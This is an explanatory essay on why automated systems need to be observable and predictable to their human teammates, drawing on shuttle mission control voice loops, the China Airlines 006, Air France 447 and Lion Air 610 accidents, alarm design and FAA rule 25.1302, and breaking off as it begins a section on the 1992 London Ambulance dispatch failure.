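# Automation that hides its actions from teammates: observability and predictability as design requirements

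## What people read from a teammate's actions, and how automation removes it

An automated system that works alongside people is observable to the extent that its teammates can tell from its feedback what it is doing, what state it is in and how close it is to its limits. It is predictable to the extent that they can anticipate what it will do next well enough to plan their own actions. Researchers in human factors engineering, the field that studies how people and technical systems work together, developed both ideas largely from problems in the highly automated airliner cockpits of the 1980s and 1990s. The automation usually did its task well, but crews lost track of it because much of what they would have seen or heard a colleague do now happened inside a computer.

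### Overheard work in mission control

NASA's control centre for the space shuttle shows how much people pick up from the work around them. About sixteen controllers sat in a front room in Houston, each watching over one part of the spacecraft, such as electrical power or the mechanical systems, with help from specialists in back rooms. They talked through headsets over voice loops, audio channels on which everyone tuned in can hear whoever speaks. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods (1999) drew on more than 130 hours of observation during parts of four missions and 27 simulations. A controller typically monitored at least four loops at once: the flight director's, the one to the astronauts, the one to the controller's own back room, and a conference loop for colleagues with connected systems. Controllers were allowed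 to speak on only some of the loops they could hear. The researchers judged listening in to be the system's most important function.

During mission STS-76, the controller for mechanical systems announced over the flight director's voice loop that there was a hydraulic leak. Many other controllers immediately began to monitor the loop on which the mechanical team talked to its back room. The team first recommended shortening the mission from seven days to three. Soon afterwards every controller had to estimate how that would affect his or her own system, and those who had listened in had a head start.

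Controllers also used the loops to interpret their own data. In one simulation, a controller could not explain an abrupt change in her data until she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed. Before calling a colleague, controllers would listen to that colleague's back-room loop for a while to judge how busy he or she was. The flight director and the astronaut who spoke to the crew sat next to each other but did most of their talking over the loop so that others could hear.

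All of this evidence is observational. Patterson and colleagues had no group of controllers who worked without voice loops, so they could not measure how much worse such a group would do. Their study is still good evidence of what experienced people choose to rely on. For example, some controllers who had no part in STS-76 followed its ascent by listening to the loops in an empty room, although they could have watched from the observation deck. They said they learned more that way.

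Voice radio in air traffic control also informs crews who are not part of an exchange. The aircraft in one sector normally share a frequency, so a crew hears the controller put the aircraft ahead of it in a holding pattern, or hears another crew ask for a way around a storm. A text message to a single cockpit carries less risk of mishearing, which is an easy benefit to state in a specification, but the other crews lose the information they would have overheard.

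### Signals and by-products

Controllers communicated some things over the voice loops deliberately. They reported a leak to inform the flight director, for example, or called "Break! Break!" to silence everyone else. Other information was an unintended by-product of their work. When a fault spread from one shuttle system to the next, more teams had to diagnose it and the loops grew busier, so a listener could follow the fault's spread from the amount of talk.

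Signals and by-products overlap. In a study that Patterson and colleagues cite, London Underground controllers thought out loud about timetable changes during a crisis, and nearby colleagues noted whatever affected their own lines without having to interrupt. An earlier account of the shuttle loops, *Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Watts, Woods and colleagues, 1996), describes controllers who reported to the flight director partly so that the rest of the room would know. Practised teams seem to learn which by-products are useful and then produce them partly on purpose.

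Even careful designers of automation are likely to catch the deliberate signals and miss the cues that people give off as a by-product of their work. A project to automate a task normally begins with a description of the task's inputs, its outputs and who must tell whom what. Deliberate messages appear in that description, and somebody complains if the new system drops one. By-product cues are easier to miss because the person who gives one off may not know that anyone uses it. The person who uses it may never have put the habit into words, and often sits at another desk, outside the group of users whom the designers interview. Such cues also look like waste. Observers of aircraft carrier operations, whom Patterson and colleagues quote, found the constant talk on the deck's channels barely coherent at first, and only later understood that experienced crew members "monitor for deviations"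 in it. When a project aims to reduce chatter, walking about or the handling of paper, the people running it will count the loss of these cues as a success.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes two ways people can learn that a teammate is struggling. In a well-coordinated human team, the person at the controls would remark that the task was taking unusual effort. If they didn't, a supervisor in the same room could notice the effort and ask about it. An automated system that silently compensates for trouble, as autopilots have done, provides neither the remark nor the visible strain.

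### Joint activity and its requirements

In joint activity, each party's actions depend on what the others do, so they must coordinate. The term comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who used it to analyse conversation. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. Under its definition, an activity is joint if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are working in parallel rather than jointly, as are two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together.

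Interdependence is the relation in which one party needs, or benefits from, something another party does or knows. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a paper on designing robots that work with people, separates "hard" dependencies, without which the joint work cannot go ahead, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. Most overhearing is of the soft kind. The shuttle controllers could have waited for the flight director to ask about a shorter mission, but they would have answered later and with less thought. Ordinary work continues without such by-products, which is another reason people don't protest when they disappear.

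Common ground is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties use to understand each other's signals. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with two anaesthetists. The senior one returns to the operating theatre during a case, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart is beating fast. The junior one answers that this is better than slow. An outsider would learn almost nothing from the exchange, but the senior doctor can gather that the heart rate had dropped, and that his colleague had treated the drop and raised the rate too far.

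Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into what the parties bring with them (such as training and local conventions), the public events of the activity so far, and the activity's current state. They treat it as a process in which people keep testing and repairing their shared understanding, because that understanding goes out of date as the work proceeds. Automation mainly affects the public events and the current state. A machine can change the situation without a public event, and its human teammates then keep relying on an understanding that was correct some minutes ago.

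According to the same group of researchers, successful joint activity requires four things. The parties must agree, usually without saying so, to work together, which the researchers call the Basic Compact. They must also be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain their common ground.

The agreement is easiest to see when it fails. Suppose Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because she knows the way. If a friend passes on his request, Bob cannot be sure that Alice has accepted it. When she turns into a series of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and drive off, while she circles back to look for him. If they had agreed face to face, each would be obliged to signal the other before leaving the convoy. Until one of them gave that signal, Alice would also have to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid short cuts that are hard to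 follow.

When people can predict what their teammates will do, they can draw conclusions even from inaction. If a team's routine calls for a certain step whenever a fault appears, a colleague who sees that nobody is taking the step can infer that there is no fault. But if the step happens out of sight, the colleague can't tell from an inactive screen whether the system is healthy or failing.

Klein's group saw a case at an Army exercise where the fourth requirement was hard to meet. A critical event appeared on the large shared display that was meant to give everyone the same view of the battlefield. The brigade commander was not sure that one of his staff officers had seen the change, and the display could not show him who had noticed it. He telephoned the officer to find out, briefly doing an aide's job. If they had been at a table with a paper map, he might have been able to tell by looking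 at the officer.

The group turned these requirements into ten challenges for anyone who wants to build automation that is a "team player":

1. The automated agent must keep its side of the agreement to work together, including its share of the upkeep of common ground.
2. It needs an adequate model of what the other participants intend and how they are getting on.
3. People and agent must be able to predict each other.
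4. People must be able to redirect the agent.
5. The agent must make its status and intentions obvious to its teammates.
6. It must register and interpret the signals of its teammates.
7. It must be able to take part in a negotiation over goals when the situation changes.
8. The planning software behind it must allow give and take, where older planners took in goals and returned a finished plan.
9. It must help to manage attention, so that people notice what matters and do not drown in what does not.
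10. All members of the team must help to keep down the cost of coordination.

According to the 2004 paper that contains the list, no automation then in existence or in prospect could enter fully into an agreement of the human kind. Several of the challenges can be met without that ability. The fifth is to make a machine's status and next action plain, which designers can do even if the machine has no grasp of agreements. This contradicts the advice developers sometimes get to build systems that people barely notice.

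The tenth challenge, controlling coordination cost, limits all the others. Coordination cost is the time and attention that people spend on signalling, monitoring and adjusting to others, and every extra indication adds to it. For example, designers usually use an alarm with a fixed threshold to show that a machine is nearing its limit. Because the threshold takes no account of the situation, in practice the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late to be useful. Voice loops happened to keep the effort of coordination low in a way that is hard to copy on a screen. People can follow several channels in the background while watching the data, and the person who makes the effort to listen is the one who stands to benefit.

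### Observability is more than available data

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already reduced the matter to two characteristics, observability and directability, which they argued designers must build in from the beginning. Directability is the extent to which teammates can redirect the system when conditions or priorities change. The paper's main contribution was to treat a good display as a basic requirement of the machine, whereas engineers had often added one after the machine was finished. Christoffersen and Woods reasoned that many combinations of people and automation perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that do not communicate.

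Woods and Sarter explain why people need both to see what the automation is doing and to be able to redirect it. Someone who can see that it is solving a problem badly but can't adjust its solution can only switch it off and take over the whole task, often while the situation is getting worse. If they can adjust the solution but can't see what the automation is doing, they will intervene at the wrong time.

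Christoffersen and Woods word observability so that it includes what the system will do next. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* lists predictability separately, which is useful because a system can have one without the other. A heating system on a fixed timer is predictable even with no display. A program that keeps adapting to its user may show every step it takes and still leave the user unable to predict the next one. Klein's group found it ironic that adaptation, which designers introduce to make a system a better partner, can make it less predictable.

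Woods and Sarter define observability by the cognitive work someone must do to extract meaning from the available data, so access to data is not enough. Their test is whether a set of displays helps people notice more than they were looking for. The shuttle controllers' screens did poorly on this test. A controller could call up the readings of any other system, but Watts and colleagues point out that no visual cue indicated when those readings had become relevant. Patterson and colleagues argue that letting everyone see everyone else's data screens would not replace the voice loops. The screens would supply raw temperatures and pressures, whereas on the loops the person best able to recognize a leak told the other controllers about it.

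In a hypothetical example, an automatic valve keeps the water in a tank at 50 per cent of its height. A leak begins and slowly worsens, and the valve, which was 40 per cent open, compensates by opening a further 3 percentage points each minute. The level stays at 50 per cent until the valve is fully open after twenty minutes, and then it starts to fall. The system logs the time, water level and valve position every second, so by then it has written 1,200 correct lines since the leak began. An operator who checks the level every few minutes during that time reads 50 per cent each time. The log would help only an operator who already suspected a leak, knew to examine the valve's position, and remembered where the valve's travel ends. The same data could also appear on the display as a bar next to the water level, showing the valve's position against its end stop, with a trace of the last ten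 minutes. An operator who glanced at it at minute five would see the valve steadily opening and have fifteen minutes to act before the level began to fall.

Two related terms come from experiments and have narrower meanings. In studies of displays, transparency is the amount of information a system shows about its actions, reasons and expected results. An experimenter can set this amount, but showing more information does not guarantee more observability, as in the example of the log. Legibility is a property of movement. A movement is legible if an observer can infer its goal early on.

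### From a lost cue to a failed recovery

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect or cannot explain. Woods and Sarter studied such events through flight simulations, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots. They found that crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays of the automation's state. Crews noticed when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. One pilot said of the small mode labels on the main flight display that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Crews who noticed a problem only from the aircraft's behaviour sometimes had too little time left to correct it.

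The finding suggests that when a cue disappears, people notice a deviation later and find it harder to interpret, which leaves them less time to recover.

The second and fourth steps are close to arithmetic. In the tank example, the operator loses up to fifteen minutes and then has only as long as the water takes to fall from 50 per cent to a dangerous level, with the valve already at its limit. The third step needs more argument. A person who has followed a process knows its history and can place a new fact in it, as the shuttle controllers did with the power failure. A person who arrives at the end sees only a result that several histories could explain. The tank could have a leak, a blocked inlet or a faulty gauge. In a field study of a desert robot by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, which *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* cites, the scientists who sent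 the commands could not see the robot carry them out. The researchers thought that a view of the robot at work would have given the team enough context to tell one kind of problem from another. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, by which greater trouble in a process demands more monitoring, communication and thought. People therefore have to reconstruct what the machine has been doing when they can least spare the attention.

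Woods and Sarter stress that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no significant consequences, because skilled people catch them or the circumstances are forgiving. Another cue may serve as well as the one that was lost, and discovering a problem late does no harm when there are hours to spare. Serious accidents require other contributing factors, such as fatigue, limited training or an unusual flight situation, and it is rarely possible to say what would have happened without one of them.

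Hindsight is another difficulty, because reviewers who know how an accident ended can nearly always find some information that the operators lacked or overlooked, and it will then look decisive. A convincing case should also identify what people used to perceive before the automation was introduced, and when they would have perceived it. Ideally, it also compares them with similar people who did the same task and still had the cue. Accident investigations seldom allow that comparison; experiments do, but usually with simpler tasks and much lower stakes.

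## Cockpit automation that corrected in silence

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 SP was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to respond to the throttle. The fault should have been manageable, since a 747 can fly on three engines and the airline's manual did not list the loss of one in cruise among its emergencies. About four minutes later the aircraft was upside down and diving. For much of that time the autopilot had compensated for the missing thrust by slowly turning the control wheel, and the captain had not noticed the wheel move.

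### How flight 006 lost control

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes the sequence captured by the flight data recorder almost second by second. Two automatic systems were flying the aircraft. One managed thrust and pitch for an economical cruise, and the autopilot steered. When the speed rose in light turbulence, the first system pulled all four throttles back, and at 1011:10 it began to push them forward again. Three engines accelerated, but the fourth stayed close to idle because a worn fuel control gave it slightly too little fuel while it was probably also supplying most of the compressed air for the cabin.

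When an aircraft loses thrust on the right, the nose swings right and the right wing drops. Pilots correct this with the rudder, which counters the swing directly. The autopilot on this aircraft could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll, and not the rudder. As it moved them, the pilots' control wheels turned too. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9 degrees.

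At 1012:42 the engine went out altogether. The aircraft slowed, and the autopilot needed more and more left wheel to keep the right wing up.

| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011:05 | 255 | centred | level |
| 1012:30 | about 250 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 1013:10 | 243 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 1013:43 | falling | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
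| 1013:58 | falling | at the limit | level, rolling right |
| 1014:33 | 225 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 1014:50 | 221 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain knew about the engine problem. He told the flight engineer to restart the engine, which was unlikely to work above 30,000 feet, and told the first officer to ask air traffic control for a lower altitude. He concentrated on the falling airspeed. At about 1014:30 he switched off the cruise system so that he could lower the nose through the autopilot. He did not see that the aircraft was by then banked about 20 degrees to the right. The speed kept falling, so at 1014:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down by hand.

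Until it was disconnected, the autopilot had been holding about 20 degrees of left wheel against the roll. Within four seconds the wheel was back at the centre. It then went as far as 59 degrees to the right, in the direction of the roll, before swinging back to the left. The aircraft fell into cloud. The horizon lines on the pilots' attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, spun to the vertical, and both pilots concluded that the indicators had failed. The flight engineer saw low readings on the other three engines and concluded that they had failed too. The NTSB found that the indicators and the three engines had been working throughout.

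The aircraft lost more than 10,000 feet in the first 33 seconds and completed a full roll. Forces of about five times gravity pinned the flight engineer against the centre console, and the air tore away large pieces of the tail. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He landed at San Francisco with two of the 274 people on board seriously injured.

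### Poor monitoring or missing feedback

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and made no recommendations. The captain's training supported these findings. Under the manufacturer's manual, pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot engaged were to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot while holding the controls firmly. He had practised engine failures on eleven simulator flights during his initial 747 training, but he used no rudder before he lost control.

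The same report also contains most of the case for a different explanation. Its investigators wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. For nearly three minutes the attitude indicator showed level wings or a slight bank to the left, and the heading drifted by only about four degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the turning control wheel showed how the situation was getting worse. The captain's regular instrument scan did not include the wheel, but he would have felt it turning if his hands had been on it.

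The cognitive scientist Donald Norman built his argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) on this accident. He thought the problem was that automation worked well in normal conditions but could not handle every abnormal one, and gave its human supervisors too little feedback to take over when it reached its limits. He rejected the common complaint that aircraft had too much automation.

He made the point with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. Both arrangements are automatic from the captain's point of view, because someone or something else is flying. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the captain finds out only by chance. A first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason.

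Norman set two other cases beside flight 006. One comes from a report a captain filed with NASA's voluntary reporting system in 1987. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that tank 3 was going down although he was feeding all the engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. He had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from one wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds. The autopilot on flight 006 had behaved in much the same way. This crew caught the problem because the second officer mentioned a reading he did not understand.

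The other case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The captain, who was flying, had become incapacitated and may already have been dead. The first officer had made nearly all the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered callouts and often flew low. He was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman cites an earlier simulator study at United Airlines in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman concludes that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a machine or a person.

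The Cape Cod case also weakens Norman's thought experiment a little. A human at the controls gives a running commentary only if the crew usually does so, and Norman's imagined first officer is talkative. Norman planned a formal experiment to compare the two situations, but he reports only an informal trial of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer in that trial had read the incident report beforehand but still failed to notice the wheel's position.

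The recorder times from flight 006 show roughly when each explanation applies. Until 1013:58, the instruments that a pilot normally scans gave almost no hint of a control problem, so blaming the captain's monitoring for that period means expecting him to have watched something that pilots do not routinely watch. After that, the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator he was looking at, showed a growing bank to the right for about 50 seconds. Better feedback about the autopilot would have made him more likely to check the attitude indicator, but the information was in its usual place, and the NTSB's criticism is fair for this period.

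### Three later accidents

On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 turboprop was circling on autopilot in freezing drizzle and rain near Roselawn, Indiana. A ridge of ice built up behind the inflatable strips that clear the front of the wing. It disturbed the air over the ailerons until the airflow pulled them sharply to one side. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled, and all 68 people on board died. A pilot flying by hand in such conditions may feel the controls grow lighter or begin to pull, but a pilot using the autopilot cannot feel this. For this reason, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered crews of many turboprops in 1996 to stop using the autopilot in severe icing. Roselawn is a less clear example of masking than flight 006, because the ailerons moved suddenly at the end and it is hard to know how much warning a pilot flying by hand would have had.

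On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, the hidden action was a pilot's rather than the automation's. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of the Airbus A330 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot in the right-hand seat pulled the nose up and kept pulling for much of the descent, so the aircraft stalled and stayed stalled. Each A330 pilot has a small sidestick by the outer wall of the cockpit, and the two sticks do not move together. In an aircraft with linked control columns, the other pilot's column would have moved back too. On flight 447, the pilot in the left seat, and the captain when he came back from his rest, had to work out from the instruments what their colleague was doing. He did not tell them that he had been pulling back until the last minute before the aircraft hit the water. All 228 people on board died. Linked sticks might not have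 been enough to save the aircraft, since the crew already had a stall warning that sounded for long periods and an altimeter that showed them losing height, but they would have given the crew one more cue that needed no interpretation.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, were struggling with a function they did not know existed, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it so that the new aircraft would pitch and feel like the previous 737. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that pilots adjust, or trim, to relieve pressure on the control column. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct how the pilots could have interpreted what it was doing.

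A faulty sensor on the left side of the aircraft triggered the captain's stall warning at takeoff, shaking the control column for the whole flight. Other alerts followed because the left and right instruments disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which relied on the same faulty sensor and began to trim the nose down.

On a 737 a pilot can normally stop runaway trim by pulling the column the other way, because a switch under the cockpit floor then cuts off the trim motor. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing's design disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling the column therefore stopped the trim if the autopilot was moving it, but not if MCAS was. Barshi and colleagues point out that a pilot who did not know which system was trimming could not predict this behaviour at all, even though it was completely predictable to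 a designer with the logic diagram.

The captain countered MCAS 21 times with the trim switch under his thumb, which kept the aircraft flying, but he never mentioned it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully conscious of what he was doing while the column shook in his hands. He then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had been compensating, without saying so, for automation that did not report its own actions, and this left the first officer as unprepared to take over as the captain of flight 006 had been.

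The second MAX accident suggests that telling crews about MCAS would not have been a complete remedy. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about the system and how to disable it.

### Why an alarm at the limit is a weak remedy

After an accident like that of flight 006, the first proposal is usually an alarm that sounds when the autopilot reaches its limit. On that flight, the alarm would have sounded at 1013:43, when the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. That warning might have prevented the accident, since the pilots could use the rudder and turn the wheel much further than the autopilot could.

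The warning would also have sounded at a bad time, when the autopilot could no longer hold the aircraft and the crew were already busy with the engine, the radio and the airspeed. The wings passed through level 15 seconds later. Pilots who hear that an autopilot has reached its limit are likely to disconnect it, which removes the only correction the aircraft has unless they are gripping the wheel and know which way to hold it.

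An alarm set lower, at 7 degrees, would have sounded more than a minute before the limit, but it might also sound on ordinary flights, and crews learn to ignore alarms that do. On that flight, the autopilot held the wheel between 6 and 10 degrees for about a minute and a half while the aircraft stayed perfectly steady. Gusts or a slight fuel imbalance could presumably require similar angles on an ordinary day.

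No single alarm setting solves this problem, because the warning time depends on the wheel's speed as well as its position. If an alarm sounds at angle *a*, the limit is at angle *L* and the wheel turns at a steady rate *r*, the crew get (*L* − *a*)/*r* of warning. After the engine of flight 006 went out, the wheel moved from about 7 to about 20 degrees in 30 seconds. At that rate, an alarm set at 15 degrees would have sounded 18 seconds before the wheel reached the limit. With a slow fuel leak that added one degree a minute, the same alarm would sound almost eight minutes before the limit. The alarm would sound the same in both cases, so the crew could not tell from it whether they had seconds or minutes.

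A modern airliner has dozens of alarms. Norman wrote in 1989 that each instrument had its own single threshold and its own buzzer or message, which together produced many unreliable warnings. On Lion Air 610, a faulty sensor made the control column shake continuously to warn of a stall that was not happening. The pilots also had to deal with several other alerts at the same time, and none of the warnings identified the bad sensor or the system that was moving the trim.

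Norman suggested a better trigger. The autopilot could signal when it was compensating more than usual, or more than when the crew first engaged it. Such a warning allows for the conditions of each flight, and it would have come early both on flight 006 and during the fuel leak. Someone would still have to decide how large an increase should trigger it.

### A continuous display of effort and margin

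The alternative is a continuous display like the valve bar in the example of the leaking tank. On flight 006 such a bar could have shown how far the autopilot had turned the wheel, from zero to the 22.9-degree limit, with a trace of the last few minutes beside it. The bar would have been about 30 per cent full at 1012:30 and nearly 90 per cent full at 1013:10. The trace would have bent sharply upwards when the engine went out, so a pilot who looked at 1013:10 would have seen that the autopilot had come close to its limit within half a minute of the engine failure.

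The trace would have been more useful than a countdown. At 1013:10, a computer extrapolating from the previous 30 seconds would have predicted that the wheel would reach its limit in about seven seconds. It took 33 because the movement had slowed. With a trace, pilots can see such a change of pace and judge it for themselves.

Such a display would also have helped pilots apply the remedy. The manual told them to trim the rudder until the wheel was nearly centred. As they trimmed, the bar would have fallen back towards zero, showing them when they had trimmed enough to disconnect the autopilot without a lurch.

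One objection is that the 747's control wheel, which was large and directly in front of both pilots, already displayed the autopilot's effort continuously. The captain of flight 006 did not notice it, and neither did Norman's second officer in the simulator, even though he knew the story. When the wheel is 20 degrees off centre, nothing on it shows that the limit is 23, and it moves too slowly to catch the eye. A bar with an end stop would be easier to read, but somebody would still have to look at it, and the captain's eyes were fixed on the airspeed. The first officer would have been better placed to watch it, because the engine checklists gave him nothing to do, and he was the one who told the captain that the aircraft was banking.

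Norman was cautious about solutions. He thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for rising wheel deflection or a falling fuel level, but the next accident would involve some other system and a slightly different anomaly. Nobody yet knew how to build automation that would notice unusual trends in general and mention them as naturally as a colleague would. Earlier attempts either gave too little information or were as annoying as a nagging back-seat driver. He also thought designers so often leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so to them the job seems finished.

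Norman argued that automation should become either less intelligent or more so. In practice, manufacturers have mostly made it more capable. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports on a pilots' safety forum where the Airbus test pilot Terry Lutz described current aircraft that can lose an engine during a take-off at maximum weight and still keep their wings level and their heading steady. An autopilot limited to 22.9 degrees of wheel would not be the weak point of such an aircraft. Mike Carriker, a chief pilot at Boeing, described switches between flight control modes that produce no bump or thump for the pilot to feel. He presented this as an improvement, and it does improve the aircraft's handling, but it also removes a cue that the mode has changed.

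David Woods said at the same forum that automation puts a "layer of apparent simplicity" over a growing number of connected parts. Everything runs smoothly until the crew has to deal with a cascade of failures. As automation becomes more capable, crews take over less often, and a crew that has seldom had to take over probably needs more help from the displays when it does.

### What surprises pilots

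A few accidents cannot show how often pilots lose track of their automation. In the late 1980s, researchers began to collect evidence from ordinary flying and training. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along a route the pilots enter. They asked airline pilots to describe specific incidents with the system, and they observed pilots who were retraining for aircraft with computerised cockpits. They also tested in an experiment how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing. Pilots could report only the surprises they noticed. Observers could also see the ones pilots missed, but only in training.

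Woods and Sarter later concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three were present on Lion Air 610. On flight 006, the captain should have known that the autopilot could not use the rudder, so the gap in understanding was smaller and weak feedback explains more of what happened.

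The interviews suggest that airlines were working around these conditions without removing them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach the systems fully, so they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. One said the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to switch it off. Designers who heard about the same incidents tended to answer that the system had performed as designed.

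In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 per cent of the answers were complete and correct. For the hardest event, a display that shows only what the system is doing would not be enough, because many pilots would see the behaviour and still not know the reason for it. The wide range also suggests that the pilots' general competence was not the problem, since one would then expect them to do about equally badly on all five events.

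Being out of the control loop impairs people's performance even when they understand the system. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately than operators in control. The NTSB drew on research by the same pair when it discussed flight 006, and concluded that a pilot needs time to work out the aircraft's state before he can usefully take over. The captain of flight 006 had no such time because the aircraft was already banked 64 degrees when he intervened.

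More than thirty years after Norman's paper, Dekker and Woods returned to the problem in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). They examine literal-minded automation, which cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real one. Such a system can take the right action for the situation in its model and do harm in the real situation. It is strong if it has the authority to carry out the action, and silent if the people around it get no indication that anything is wrong. They argue that the risk grows as organisations deploy more autonomous systems.

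MCAS fits this description closely. Its sensor indicated an approaching stall, it could move the stabiliser repeatedly, and the crew had no clear sign that it was active. Flight 006 fits less well. Its autopilot measured the roll correctly but had too little authority to stop it, so it was silent without being wrong or especially strong. Silence alone can therefore endanger a crew, which supports the priority that *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) takes from Dekker and Woods. Designers cannot rule out every error, and they often have good reasons to give automation authority. They can at least stop it from being silent by showing its current state, the changes it is about to make, and any change it should have made but did not.

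Barshi gives Korean Air Lines flight 007 as an example of a change that did not happen. Soviet forces shot the plane down in 1983 after it strayed off its route. The pilots probably did not realise that their autopilot was still holding a heading and had never switched to the navigation system.

### The rule that behaviour must be predictable

FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added a legal requirement on this subject, 14 CFR 25.1302, to the US design standards for large transport aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the aims were to reduce crew errors caused by design, let crews detect and manage the errors that still occur, and remove differences from the European standards. The corresponding EASA text uses nearly the same words.

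The central provision in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations) requires the operationally relevant behaviour of installed equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous". The equipment must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits their task. In the terms used for joint activity, the rule covers predictability and directability.

The rule says less about observability. It requires that crews can be aware of how their own actions affect the aircraft, if safe operation depends on it. The crew of flight 006 needed to be aware of what the autopilot was doing, which that requirement does not cover. Other provisions fill part of the gap. The rule also requires manufacturers to provide the information crews need for their tasks, and a separate section on autopilots and similar systems, which the U.S. Department of Transportation quotes in its design guidance, requires indications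 that minimise confusion about the system's behaviour. A regulator could use these provisions to insist on a display of remaining margin, but neither explicitly requires one.

The FAA issued an advisory circular on the same day as the rule to help manufacturers show compliance. It gives guidance on the design and evaluation of controls, displays, system behaviour and the way systems work together. Manufacturers can compare the system with one that is already certified, describe and analyse the design, or run trials with pilots in simulators and in flight. A comparison on paper may show that a function does what an earlier one did, but only a trial with pilots who have no inside knowledge is likely to reveal that they cannot predict what the function will do.

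The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, four years after the rule appeared, but that does not establish that the rule applied to it. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and the requirements for such versions depend on when the manufacturer applied for approval and on exceptions for parts of the design carried over from the older model.

If the rule did apply, the outcome would have depended on whose predictions count. The floor switch that MCAS disabled behaved the same way every time, so an engineer could have called it predictable. Barshi and colleagues propose that manufacturers formally model what the machine does and what the pilot knows, and compare the two models before the aircraft flies. In their model of the trim system, a single small diagram shows the conflict over the switch.

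## The ambulance control room that lost its paper forms, London 1992

Until October 1992, London Ambulance Service staff wrote each emergency call on a sheet of paper, which four or five people handled before an ambulance set off. On 26 October the service removed the paper and relied on a computer to choose the ambulances, but it brought back printed forms the next afternoon. By then patients had waited far longer than usual, and some incidents had received more than one ambulance while others had received none. Without the paper, a whole room of people had lost their usual means of following each other's work, whereas on flight 006 a captain had missed the movement of one control wheel.

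South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which ran the service, commissioned an independent inquiry. The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the failure in enough detail that we can ask, at each step, what staff would have noticed under the old paper system.

### One form for each call

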